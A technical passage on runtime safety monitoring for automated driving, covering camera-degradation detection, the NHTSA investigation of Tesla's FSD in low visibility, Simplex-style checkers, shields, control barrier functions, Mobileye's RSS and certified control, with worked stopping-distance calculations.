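A mismatch between camera and lidar does not show which sensor is wrong, since lidar can also make errors, such as reporting spray as an obstacle. On an empty road the sensors have no detections to compare, so a camera can be useless for several minutes before the first mismatch. Fog can degrade both sensors so that they miss the same obstacle, and then no mismatch appears. In *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, a paper on driver-assistance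 systems (ADAS), Aher (2026) points out that cross-sensor checks reveal a problem only after the outputs have diverged, when the vehicle may already have lost valuable reaction time.

A pure end-to-end policy has no obstacle lists to compare. Engineers can run separate camera and lidar modules just for monitoring, but they then have to build and maintain much of the perception software that the end-to-end design was meant to replace.

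### Measuring the quality of the image

A monitor can also examine the image alone, using standard quality scores such as BRISQUE and NIQE, which compare its pixel statistics with those of clean photographs. Aher objects that these scores measure how good an image looks, which is a poor guide to whether it is safe to drive by. A slightly hazy image may still show every car, while a small smear can hide a pedestrian and barely change the overall statistics.

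Aher's alternative is a small network that takes one camera image and estimates the severity of twelve kinds of damage, including fog, glare, motion blur and a blocked lens, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It combines them into a health score H:

H = (1 − s₁)^k₁ × (1 − s₂)^k₂ × … × (1 − s₁₂)^k₁₂

Each s is the severity of one kind of damage, and each k is a weight that reflects how dangerous that kind is. A blocked lens has a weight of 1.84 and darkened corners have a weight of 0.77. With a severity of 0.3 and no other damage, the blocked lens gives a score of 0.7^1.84, or 0.52, and the darkened corners give 0.76. Aher treats scores below 0.6 as critical and those from 0.6 to 0.9 as degraded. Multiplication keeps one bad reading from being averaged out by eleven good ones. A plain average over the twelve kinds of damage would put both images at 97.5% of full health.

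In tests on artificially damaged images, the alarm threshold was a score of 0.8. Seven kinds of damage eventually made a standard object detector fail, and the alarm came on average 0.47 severity units before the failure. The score also did better than ordinary quality scores and the detector's own confidence, and it worked on real photographs of fog, rain and snow without retraining.

The lead of 0.47 is measured on the severity scale, not in time. If fog thickens steadily from nothing to the maximum over a minute, the lead is 28 seconds. If a car drives into a dust cloud that reaches full density in half a second, the lead is about a quarter of a second. Aher also calculated the "true" health scores with the same formula, so the average error of 0.064 measures agreement with hand-chosen weights rather than how dangerous an image is.

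Any list of the ways sensors can degrade will be incomplete. The position paper *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) argues that writing requirements for every possible kind of degradation becomes unmanageably complex and inevitably leaves gaps. It proposes that sensor, safety and driving experts identify which conditions matter within the operational design domain. This should produce a better list, but it may still omit cases such as a cracked windscreen with ice in the crack.

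### Ensembles and tests for unfamiliar data

An ensemble is a group of networks that developers train for the same task, usually from different random starting points or with different designs. If their outputs vary widely when they process the same data, this suggests that the data are not enough to determine the answer. If five networks estimate that a van is between 38 and 42 metres away, the estimate is probably sound. If the estimates range from 25 to 70 metres, the car should slow down.

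*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) applied an ensemble of perception models to simulated driving scenes. Fog density and the height of the sun affected detection more than any other weather setting. Raising the fog density from zero to about 67% consistently lowered the ensemble's performance. In one scenario, the models' confidence fluctuated over time, which is a reason not to base an alarm on a single reading.

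Ensembles fail when all members make the same mistake. Five networks that receive the same white image may all classify the road as empty, and their agreement will wrongly indicate certainty. Nagao and Machida measured shared errors between similar detectors, which suggests that this weakness is serious. An ensemble of end-to-end policies also produces false alarms, because its members can choose different good plans even when the view is perfect. Running five large networks at once also takes a lot of computation.

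Another approach tests whether incoming sensor data resemble the training data. Developers can train a network to compress and reconstruct normal images, then treat a large reconstruction error as a sign of something unfamiliar. They can also measure how far the policy's internal features lie from those that the training data produced. These tests can detect conditions that nobody listed in advance. They may also detect unfamiliar situations in which every sensor is accurate, such as the opponent lying on the ground in the experiment by Gleave and colleagues.

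However, how unfamiliar a scene is does not reliably show how dangerous it is. A bus with a forest painted on its side is unusual but easy to avoid, while fog can hide a stopped van even if the training data contained a lot of fog. Sensor dropout makes this problem worse. If a policy trained with a blank camera image in a quarter of its practice drives, a test for unfamiliar data may not react when the camera really goes blank, because blank images were common in training. Developers who use sensor dropout therefore need a separate test of sensing quality.

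A correct alarm may also come too late to be very helpful, because the unfamiliar scene may result from a mistake the policy has already made, such as letting the car cross the centre line.

### Why "clear road" can mean two things

A perception module reports no obstacle both when the road is empty and when it misses an obstacle. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a van is standing 100 metres ahead, and a camera module detects such a van 99% of the time in clear air but only 30% of the time in fog. If the module reports "clear road", the chance that a van is there is about 1 in 10,000 in clear air and 70 in 10,000 in fog, although the report is the same in both cases.

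A car with radar can detect the difference when the radar returns an echo from the van. A car with only cameras has to infer it from images that the fog has degraded. It can use clues such as lane markings fading out at a shorter distance, lower contrast, or the camera failing to detect a sign that, according to the map, should be visible by now. Comparing cameras with overlapping views can reveal mud on one lens, but not fog, which affects them all. Low sun is also difficult because a washed-out patch can be mistaken for open road.

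Many RL policies output a probability for each possible action, which reflects how strongly training favoured that action for similar inputs. A high probability therefore does not show that the sensors are working well or that the situation is familiar. On a straight road in fog, a policy might give "continue" a probability of 97% because continuing nearly always earned reward when no obstacle was visible. Behind a stopped van in perfect light, it might split its probability evenly between braking and passing because both work, so it would be less confident there than in the fog, even though its sensing was better.

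Training settings also affect a policy's confidence. RL developers often add a bonus for spreading probability across actions so that the policy keeps exploring, and a larger bonus produces a less confident policy even with the same sensors. Object detectors have a similar weakness. Aher notes that they can still produce high-confidence outputs on badly degraded images.

### How early the alarm has to come

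The distance a car needs to stop is

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is its speed, t the reaction time and a the braking deceleration. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with a reaction time of 1 second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car travels 30 metres before the brakes act and 75 metres while braking, or 105 metres in all.

If fog limits sight to 60 metres, setting d to 60 gives v² + 12v − 720 = 0, so the car can stop within its view from at most about 21.5 metres per second (77 km/h). If it continues at 30 metres per second and a stopped van appears 60 metres ahead, the car travels 30 metres before braking starts and hits the van at about 23 metres per second.

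To slow to 21.5 metres per second by the time its view shrinks to 60 metres, the car needs about 30 metres for its 1-second reaction time and 36 metres for braking. The alarm therefore has to come about 66 metres, or 2.4 seconds, before the car reaches the fog. A monitor that only measures how degraded the current image is will often be too late. Unless the monitor detects the fog bank ahead, the car will have to slow down after entering and may hit anything standing in the first stretch.

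Overestimating visibility is also dangerous. If the software estimates 80 metres when the true visibility is 60, the corresponding "safe" speed is 25.6 metres per second, and the car would hit the van at about 15.5 metres per second.

Engineers can make an alarm more trustworthy by waiting for several bad readings in a row, but waiting uses up road. Suppose a monitor takes ten readings a second. In clear air, 1% of its readings are wrongly bad, and in fog 90% are correctly bad. If the errors are independent, the results are:

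| Bad readings required in a row | False alarms in clear air | Average delay in fog | Distance covered at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 360 an hour | 0.1 seconds | 3 metres |
| 3 | One in 28 hours | 0.4 seconds | 11 metres |
| 5 | One in 280,000 hours | 0.7 seconds | 21 metres |

Real errors are not independent, so requiring five bad readings in a row prevents fewer false alarms than it would if they were. If low sun between two buildings disrupts sensing for two seconds on an otherwise clear road, it produces twenty bad readings in a row. A monitor that ignores such episodes has to wait more than two seconds, and at 30 metres per second the vehicle travels the entire 60 metres of visibility in that time.

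How long a system should wait before responding to a doubtful reading depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. In July 2026, US regulators closed an investigation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the regulator cited a low demonstrated hazard and found that the braking did not bring the cars close enough to the vehicles behind them to cause a collision. Reports had also fallen from 300 when the investigation opened to 19 in 2025. This suggests that a brief, mild slowdown is a low-risk response to a doubtful reading. A full stop on a motorway does more harm, as does a warning that sounds so often that drivers learn to ignore it.

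### The US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

The most detailed public case about degradation detection concerns Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD relies only on cameras, which Tesla defends as cheaper and simpler. The system is supervised, so its fallback is a human driver who must watch the road and take over. An inattentive driver may need more than the 1 second assumed above to react. With a reaction time of 2.5 seconds, the highest safe speed in the same fog drops from 21.5 to 15.7 metres per second.

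The regulator, NHTSA, opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million vehicles on 17 October 2024. Its opening summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the car struck and killed a pedestrian.

NHTSA closed the evaluation on 18 March 2026 and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. According to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), published that day, Tesla built a degradation detection system when it began dropping radar in mid-2021, and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA in June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection system the next day.

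By March 2026 the count had reached nine crashes, still with one death. In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that FSD had failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, had given no alert until immediately before the impact, or both. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions with missing or late alerts, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. One would expect both late alerts and missed vehicles if the driving software and the monitor used the same degraded images, but NHTSA has not published enough about the monitor to confirm this.

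Tesla's main reply is that it has improved the system with an update. It estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla also said that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

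According to NHTSA, Tesla made a stronger claim to investors in April 2025, that a breakthrough called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation its cameras suffer in glare. If this means working from the sensor's raw light measurements, before processing turns them into a picture, it could well preserve detail that the processing discards. It could not recover detail where the sensor has reached its maximum reading. It also would not help much in fog or dust, which scatter the light from a stopped van before it reaches the lens.

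The upgraded investigation covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and adds six incidents for analysis. NHTSA also widened its stated concern to include the detection system "both as originally deployed and later updated". The agency must conduct an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

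In July, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 questions, many of them about the trade-off between false alarms and late ones. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility after it first appears and then to alert the driver, and what confidence threshold triggers each alert. It requests counts of correct alarms, false alarms and missed cases for two versions of the detection software. It also asks what Tesla changed to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes increased missed detections.

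NHTSA also asked Tesla why a 2024 update turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and whether Tesla tested the effect on drivers. A quieter alert makes false alarms less annoying, so a company could trigger it sooner, but an inattentive driver is also more likely to miss it.

In the letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for everything connected with an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to the limits of relying on cameras alone. NHTSA does not say in the letter what the document contains. It also asks Tesla to account for public statements such as "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions", because drivers who believe them may be slower to take over.

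This evidence does not establish a defect, and the July letter still refers to an "alleged defect". NHTSA selected these cases because they ended in crashes, so they cannot show how often the system detected poor visibility in time, though the counts NHTSA has requested could. The published documents also do not show that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us" and false braking (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The answers do not appear to be public. In October, Digital Trends (2026) still listed the case as an engineering analysis, and NHTSA does not appear to have closed it or sought a recall since. Tesla has meanwhile begun releasing version 15 of FSD, and Musk told shareholders in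 December that 1.7 million customers pay for the system, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026). The investigation covers every version, so NHTSA will have to decide how relevant crashes under older software are to the version drivers use now.

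## Adding an independent checker and a backup controller

An independent checker accepts or rejects each path or command that the policy proposes, and a simpler backup controller takes over after a rejection. Because the checker examines the policy's decisions, it can catch a bad decision made from good data, which a monitor that examines only the sensors cannot do. Engineers then have to prove that the checker and the backup are safe, which is feasible if both are small, instead of proving that the policy is safe, which is very hard for a large network.

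### The Simplex architecture

Engineers first proposed this arrangement, called the Simplex architecture, as a safe way to try out new controllers on machines where a mistake could be disastrous. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts. An untrusted high-performance controller, such as an RL policy, normally runs the machine. A simple safe controller is the backup, and a monitor decides which of the two is in control. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. Airliners use it too. *Certified Control* cites the Boeing 777, whose complex main controller runs alongside a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747.

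The monitor has to switch while the backup can still succeed. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) calls the states in which it can the recoverable region, and illustrates this with a ground rover whose backup simply brakes as hard as possible. The rover is in the recoverable region if

v² / (2a) < d

where v is its speed, a its maximum braking and d the distance to the nearest obstacle. The monitor rejects any command that would take the rover out of this region before the next check.

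A car approaching a stopped van at 14 metres per second needs 14 metres to stop if it can brake at 7 metres per second squared. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car covers 1.4 metres between checks, so the monitor has to reject "continue" once the gap falls below 15.4 metres. With two checks a second, the limit is 21 metres. If the monitor waits until the gap is 10 metres, the car hits the van at about 7.5 metres per second even under full braking.

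Moving traffic makes the region harder to calculate. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* computes every position the car could reach over a short period and switches to the safety controller if any of them overlaps an obstacle or a position another vehicle could reach. These sets of positions grow when the period is longer or the other vehicle's behaviour is less certain, so the monitor intervenes sooner.

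The recoverable region also depends on what the backup can do. A backup that can steer as well as brake can rescue the car from more situations, which lets the policy stay in control for longer, but such a backup is harder to verify. Bansal, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic Redundancy*, point out that the original Simplex design requires the safe controller to do the machine's whole job, and argue that nobody has managed this for driving without more or less copying the existing driving software. The backup in a car therefore usually only has to reach a safe state.

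Even a limited backup can prevent many crashes. *SafetyNet* (2021) tested a learned driving planner in simulation, with and without a fallback layer that replaced unsafe paths. The layer cut collisions by 95%, close calls by 40% and uncomfortably hard braking by 92%. It often intervened because a path left the drivable surface or ran into the predicted position of another road user.

### Shields and control barrier functions

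Simplex takes control away from the policy altogether. Two related methods leave the policy in control but restrict its choice of actions.

A shield works with a simplified model of the world that has a finite number of states. It allows an action only if

every state that could follow the action lies in W

where W is the set of states from which the car can avoid an unsafe state indefinitely, whatever other road users do within the model. Engineers compute W before the car drives. They begin with all the states that are not themselves unsafe, remove any state in which every available action could lead outside the set, and repeat until nothing more drops out.

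Suppose a shield checks the car once a second. If the car is travelling at 14 metres per second and is 30 metres from the van, "continue" leaves a gap of 16 metres, which is enough to stop, so the shield allows it. If the car is 20 metres away, "continue" would leave only 6 metres, so the shield blocks it. The policy can still choose between braking and steering around the van, as long as the car stays in W. The main drawback is that the number of states grows very quickly with the number of road users, so designers have to use a coarse model.

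Control barrier functions handle continuous speeds and distances. Engineers choose a safety margin h that is positive or zero in every safe state, and require that

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but only in proportion to what is left of it, so it never falls below zero. Software then finds the action closest to the policy's own that meets this condition.

For the car and the van, a natural margin is the distance left over after braking, h = d − v²/(2b), where b is the maximum braking. Working out how h changes over time gives a limit on the acceleration a:

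a ≤ b × (γh/v − 1)

With b = 7 and γ = 0.5 per second, the limits for a car travelling at 14 metres per second are:

| Distance to the van | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 70 metres | 56 metres | 7 m/s² (no restriction in practice) |
| 42 metres | 28 metres | 0 (the car may not speed up) |
| 28 metres | 14 metres | −3.5 m/s² |
| 14 metres | 0 | −7 m/s² (full braking) |

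A Simplex monitor with the same brakes would not intervene until about 15 metres, and then it would brake fully. The barrier function starts to slow the car much earlier and more gently, and a larger γ would make it act later and more sharply. Full braking always satisfies the condition, so the software always has at least one permitted action.

Both methods need the distance to the van, so engineers who apply them to a pure end-to-end policy have to add a perception module.

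Engineers can apply these restrictions during RL training as well as on the road. A policy that trains with a shield can explore without crashing, which is valuable on a real robot, but it may come to depend on the shield. If the shield always brakes in time, a policy that races towards stopped vans never receives the CaRL reward's collision penalty, so it has little reason to slow down by itself. On the road, the policy would be dangerous whenever the shield failed. Penalizing the policy each time the shield intervenes should reduce this problem.

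If engineers add the shield only in operation, the policy has already learned to avoid collisions without it, and they can measure how often the policy fails on its own. They can also change the shield without retraining the policy. But the shield's interventions may put the car in situations that the policy rarely encountered in training. For example, after the shield stops the car close behind a van, the policy might keep trying to pull out while the shield keeps blocking it. For redundancy, it is probably better to train the policy to drive safely without the shield first, and then train it some more with the shield on.

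### A rule for following distance

The van in these examples stands still. To check a path through moving traffic, engineers also have to decide how badly other drivers might behave. Mobileye addressed this problem in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which expresses the legal duty to take reasonable care in mathematics. RSS is meant to keep a car from ever causing a crash, but it can't guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car surrounded by traffic cannot stop others from hitting it.

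One of its five basic rules is not to hit anyone from behind. The rule assumes a bad case in which the lead car suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. The following car accelerates throughout its response time, then brakes at a rate it can guarantee. The minimum safe distance is

d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the following car's speed, t its response time, a its highest acceleration during that time and b its guaranteed braking. The lead car's speed is u, and B is the hardest braking that the model expects from it.

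Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, with t = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared:

- During the response time, the following car covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second.
- It then needs 21² / (2 × 4) = 55.1 metres to stop.
- The lead car stops in 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres.

The minimum distance is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres, a gap of two seconds.

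Mobileye proves by induction that a car that follows the rule never hits the car ahead. While the gap is safe, no collision can happen. When the gap first becomes unsafe, the formula ensures that the car has just enough room to respond and brake until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. In traffic, software calculates a limit for each nearby vehicle and applies the strictest one.

The proof holds only if the lead car brakes no harder than B. Raising B makes this assumption safer but the driving more cautious. If B were infinite, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as already stopped, and the required gap would grow to about 65 metres. Traffic could not flow normally at such distances, so Mobileye wants regulators to set the values. The gap depends just as much on the car's own brakes. If the car could guarantee braking at 6 metres per second squared instead of 4, the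 gap would shrink to 22 metres.

RSS makes a good checker because an engineer can work through the rule by hand and see why it rejected a path. But the formula takes its speeds and distances from perception. If perception puts the lead car's speed at 22 metres per second when it is 20, RSS calculates a minimum gap of 35 metres instead of 40. If perception misses the lead car, RSS sets no minimum gap.

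### Primary, guardian and fallback

RSS also requires the positions of the lanes, and three perception systems might give three slightly different answers. A majority vote does not work here for the same reason it does not work for driving plans. Mobileye's solution is a scheme called primary-guardian-fallback. The primary system produces an answer, such as the position of the lane or a path for the car. The guardian only judges whether that answer is valid. If it is, the car uses it; otherwise, the car uses the answer from a fallback system.

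Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz state that if each of the three systems fails with probability e at most, and the failures are independent, then the whole scheme fails with a probability of order e². The exact figure follows from listing the ways in which the car can end up with a wrong answer:

- The primary is wrong and the guardian approves it: e × e.
- The primary is wrong, the guardian rejects it, and the fallback is wrong too: e × (1 − e) × e.
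- The primary is right, but the guardian rejects it and the fallback is wrong: (1 − e) × e × e.

Together these come to

e² + 2e²(1 − e) = 3e² − 2e³

which is exactly the failure probability of a two-out-of-three vote, or about 3 in a million when e is 0.001. For yes-or-no decisions, the scheme is in fact the same as a vote. Mobileye gives the example of a camera as primary, a radar as guardian and a lidar as fallback, which together decide whether to brake. If the camera and radar agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, the lidar sides with one of them and so forms a majority.

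This design suits end-to-end policies better than voting because the guardian can accept any good plan without comparing two. But the formula assumes that the fallback is no more likely to fail after the primary has failed, which is doubtful when the fallback must start from wherever the primary left the car.

Mobileye uses end-to-end driving only as a minor part of its system. Its network has an extra output that produces control commands directly. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz consider this acceptable for a redundant component, which can be allowed to fail fairly often.

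### What Waymo, Nvidia and BMW have built

Waymo's robotaxis have a checker called an onboard validation layer, which the company describes as a separate, AI-based safety system that checks every path the main system proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that the company uses it because pure end-to-end systems did not meet its safety bar at its scale of operation. Waymo has a commercial interest in saying so, since several of its rivals are building such systems, but it has also driven far more miles without a human at the wheel than they have.

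The layer is itself partly AI, unlike the small, verified monitor in the Simplex design. Waymo says the layer uses techniques such as reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. These may help it judge complicated situations, but they also make it harder to prove correct.

Waymo duplicates the computers as well. Its *A look under our trunk* (2026) compares them to two independent engines that normally share the work, with either able to take over if the other has a fault. This protects the car from a burnt-out processor, but not from a design mistake in software that both computers run.

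Nvidia sells carmakers a design with two complete sets of driving software. An end-to-end AI stack drives, while a classical stack that follows explicit rules runs in parallel as a safety fallback. According to TechInformed, chief executive Jensen Huang said at a trade show in January 2026 that a "policy and safety evaluator" returns control to the simpler stack when the system is not very confident. Nvidia lists perception, automatic emergency braking and collision warning among its rule-based safety functions.

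The first production car to use this design is the Mercedes-Benz CLA, where NVIDIA classes it as level 2 driver assistance. A human driver supervises and is the final backup, so the design's record there will be weak evidence of how well the classical stack could manage alone. NVIDIA also offers its driving model with independent safety checks for robotaxis.

Neither company has disclosed whether its checker has its own sensing. Kani, in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, writes that the parallel stack provides redundancy across sensing, planning and execution, but doesn't specify which sensors each stack uses. Nvidia has also not explained how the evaluator measures confidence. If the evaluator relies on the AI stack's own confidence, it will miss the mistakes that policies make with high confidence in fog.

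Waymo's checker and main system may share some perception. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes one large model, the Waymo Foundation Model, that combines camera, lidar and radar data and generates both the car's paths and "signals for trajectory validation". The onboard software has a similar structure. Waymo's public descriptions don't specify whether the validation layer has other inputs, how often it rejects a path, or what the car does after a rejection. It is also not public whether the layer approved the paths that led to Waymo's 2026 recalls.

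BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which can drive without constant supervision in limited conditions, is the clearest example of a checker with separate inputs. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a main channel that fuses all the sensors to drive safely and comfortably, alongside software that calculates safety limits from individual sensor channels. If the car violates at least two of these limits, it switches to a safe fallback path. One faulty sensor therefore cannot trigger the switch alone, or prevent it if two other channels detect the danger.

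### When the checker shares the policy's perception

Suppose glare hides a stopped van from the perception software that serves both the policy and the checker. The policy proposes to continue at 50 km/h. The checker tests the path against that software's list of obstacles, finds nothing in the way and approves. This can happen even if engineers have proved the checker's rules correct, because the van is missing from the data.

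The failure formula for primary-guardian-fallback shows how much independence between the primary and the guardian matters. Its first term is the probability that the primary is wrong multiplied by the probability that the guardian then approves. If failures are independent and e = 0.001, this term is 1 in a million. If half of the primary's failures come from perception that the guardian shares, the guardian will approve at least half of the wrong answers. The term then rises to about 500 in a million, making the scheme only about twice as reliable as the primary alone. The scheme's reliability therefore depends on how often the guardian fails when the primary has failed, rather than on the guardian's average failure rate.

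Chow and colleagues trace the weakness to the Simplex design's assumption that the controller is the part most likely to fail. In a driverless car, interpreting the sensor data is more complicated and error-prone than controlling the vehicle. Simplex provides a backup for the controller but not for the interpretation, so the whole system depends on an unverified perception network.

A checker that shares the policy's perception is still useful because it catches planning errors, such as a path that cuts a corner or follows too closely. *SafetyNet*'s fallback layer relied on perception to predict where other road users would go and checked paths against those predictions, yet it prevented most of the simulated collisions. But an end-to-end policy has no clear line between perception and planning, so engineers cannot easily predict what share of its mistakes such a checker would catch.

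The next step is to give the checker its own perception software, which can be much simpler than the policy's. Bansal and colleagues observe that a car needs to know that an obstacle exists, but not what it is, to avoid a collision. When a network detects and classifies objects in one step, misclassifying an object can also make the network wrong about whether the object exists. In Tempe, for example, Uber's software discarded the woman's earlier positions each time it relabelled her. The design by Bansal and colleagues leaves classification to the main driving software and adds a safety layer that uses a classical algorithm to group lidar points into obstacles. Engineers can analyse this algorithm and state the conditions under which its guarantees hold. When the layer finds an obstacle that the main software has missed, it can brake the car, and it reports the error so that the main software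 can correct it.

In a simulator with Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, the design behaved predictably within its stated limits. The tests covered only missed obstacles and collisions straight ahead, so the result does not extend to junctions or lane changes. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) similarly adds a perception path without AI for scenes unlike anything in the training data.

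Different software does not help if both systems read the same blinded sensor. A simple lidar algorithm would save the car in the glare example, but in dense fog it might miss the van, as might every other system that relies on lidar. Real independence also requires another sensor, preferably of a different type, and separate power and computing. The factory-fitted automatic braking system on Uber's Volvo, which Uber had switched off, met most of these requirements and had its own radar and camera.

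### Certified control

Chow and colleagues doubt that a simplified perception system can solve the problem. They argue that a monitor should be verifiable (small enough for engineers to prove it correct), honest (intervening only when there is a real risk), and sound (preventing collisions across a wide range of normal conditions). In their view, a conventional monitor can have only two of these properties, because being both honest and sound requires sophisticated perception, which is too complex to verify.

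Their example is a lidar monitor in snow. Snowflakes reflect laser pulses, so a simple monitor needs a threshold for how many nearby reflections count as an obstacle. With a threshold of 90% of the points, it will miss a motorcycle, and with 10%, it will brake for snow on an empty road. Filtering out the snow would solve this, but the filter would probably make the monitor too complicated to verify. They apply the same test to existing systems. Automatic emergency braking may act too late to prevent a crash, so it is not sound. RSS can be honest and sound, but it relies on the car's full perception system, so it is not verifiable.

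The argument is persuasive but not a proof. It depends on how much perception will eventually be verifiable and how wide a range of conditions the monitor has to cover. Bansal and colleagues effectively accept a narrower range in return for a guarantee. Chow and colleagues themselves agree that monitors without all three properties can still be useful.

Their own proposal, certified control, moves the difficult work to the untrusted controller. The controller must submit each proposed action with a certificate containing sensor readings that show the action to be safe. The sensors sign their data cryptographically, so the controller can select readings but cannot invent them. The monitor then only has to check the evidence, which is usually far easier than finding it.

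For example, to continue straight, the controller selects lidar points beyond the car's stopping distance. Each point is evidence that nothing blocked the laser pulse on its way there. The monitor checks that the points cover the width and height of the lane, with no gap large enough to hide an obstacle. With the paper's settings, a certificate rules out anything wider than 3.5 centimetres at 3.7 metres, or 90 centimetres at 96 metres. At 96 metres, it would rule out a car but not a motorcycle.

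The team tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car, dropping confetti to imitate snow. The controller filtered out the confetti, and the monitor accepted the remaining points. The team then made the controller filter too aggressively, and it discarded some plastic cables that stood in for fallen branches. The missing points left a gap, so the monitor rejected the certificate. The monitor had 82 lines of code, compared with 2,231 for the controller.

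Certified control also distinguishes an open road from one where the sensors have merely detected no obstacle, because a certificate requires positive evidence of open space. In dense fog, the controller could not collect enough distant points, so the monitor would block its command and the car would have to stop.

This approach works less well for cameras, because a pixel does not show how far away something is. For lane markings, the monitor checks that the proposed lines are parallel, a lane's width apart, and match bright edges in the image. It caught several errors by openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, but it also rejected correct lines where the paint had faded. Each check took 0.18 seconds on a laptop, too slow for a real car. Sunlight reflected along a concrete barrier can also resemble a lane line, so the team added lidar points to show that the line lay on the ground.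 The monitor then had to rely on the controller's estimate of where the ground was, so its check again depended on an unchecked algorithm.

The lidar certificate cannot distinguish a paper bag from a falling rock, and it may miss thin horizontal objects, such as parking barriers, that fall between two rows of laser points. It also assumes that the sensors are accurate, so a lidar that has shifted on its mount could support a false certificate. A pure end-to-end policy outputs only a path, so it would need a new component to select the evidence. That component need not be trustworthy, so it is easier to add than a verified perception module.

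### The cost of unnecessary interventions

Even a very low rate of mistaken rejections can cause many unnecessary interventions across a fleet. A checker that examines ten paths a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If it wrongly rejects one good path in a million, it intervenes unnecessarily about once every 28 hours. A fleet of 4,000 robotaxis that each drive ten hours a day would have about 1,400 of these interventions daily. Mistakes tend to cluster in real driving, so the number of separate events would be lower, but still large.

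Some of these events could injure people. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* summarises TechCrunch's investigation of workplace injury records. A contractor that employs test drivers for Waymo reported 11 injuries in 2025, largely from aggressive braking. One driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after an unexplained braking event. Drivers for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, described sudden stops for nonexistent debris. The records do not connect any of these events to a checker, but they show that a false alarm can injure people when the response is hard braking.

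Too much caution can also make driving worse. *SafetyNet*'s fallback layer reduced collisions by 95% but increased passive behaviour by 29.5%, a substantial drawback that most people would still accept. The layer also reduced hard braking, so caution and comfort do not always conflict. An early, mild correction can prevent an emergency stop later, as with the barrier function that slows the car from 42 metres instead of 15.

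Mistaken rejections can raise the risk of a crash, because each one hands control to the fallback. A guardian that often rejects good answers is therefore safe only if the fallback is very reliable. Suppose the guardian in Mobileye's scheme wrongly rejects 5% of good answers instead of 0.1%, while all the other failure rates stay at 0.001. The scheme then fails about 52 times in a million instead of 3.

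Designers can reduce unnecessary interventions by requiring two sensor channels to agree, as BMW does, or by letting the policy propose another path before the backup takes over. They also need to require a safety margin before the backup returns control to the policy, or the car may alternate between the two controllers. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (2020) trains the policy on the safety controller's interventions so that it learns to avoid the situations that triggered them. In its experiments, this improved safety while preserving performance, even when the safety controller's model of the vehicle was inexact. However, retraining in this way removes only the mistakes that the checker can detect, so a fall in the number of interventions is weak evidence about the mistakes it misses.

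## Bringing the vehicle to a safe state

A backup controller that takes over from the policy cannot make a moving car safe by switching the car off. A car at 30 metres per second that brakes at 4 metres per second squared travels another 112 metres before it stops. If it cannot steer while braking on a bend with a 750-metre radius, it stops about 8 metres from its intended path, which is more than two lane widths.

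Where the vehicle stops also matters. Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018) write in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* that simply stopping could be very risky in places such as a tunnel or the left lane of a motorway.

### What the standards require

SAE J3016, the industry's standard vocabulary for automated driving, defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A level 3 system may rely on a driver to take over, but a level 4 or 5 system must be able to reach this condition by itself. The vehicle may stop in its lane or off the road, depending on the fault and the surroundings.

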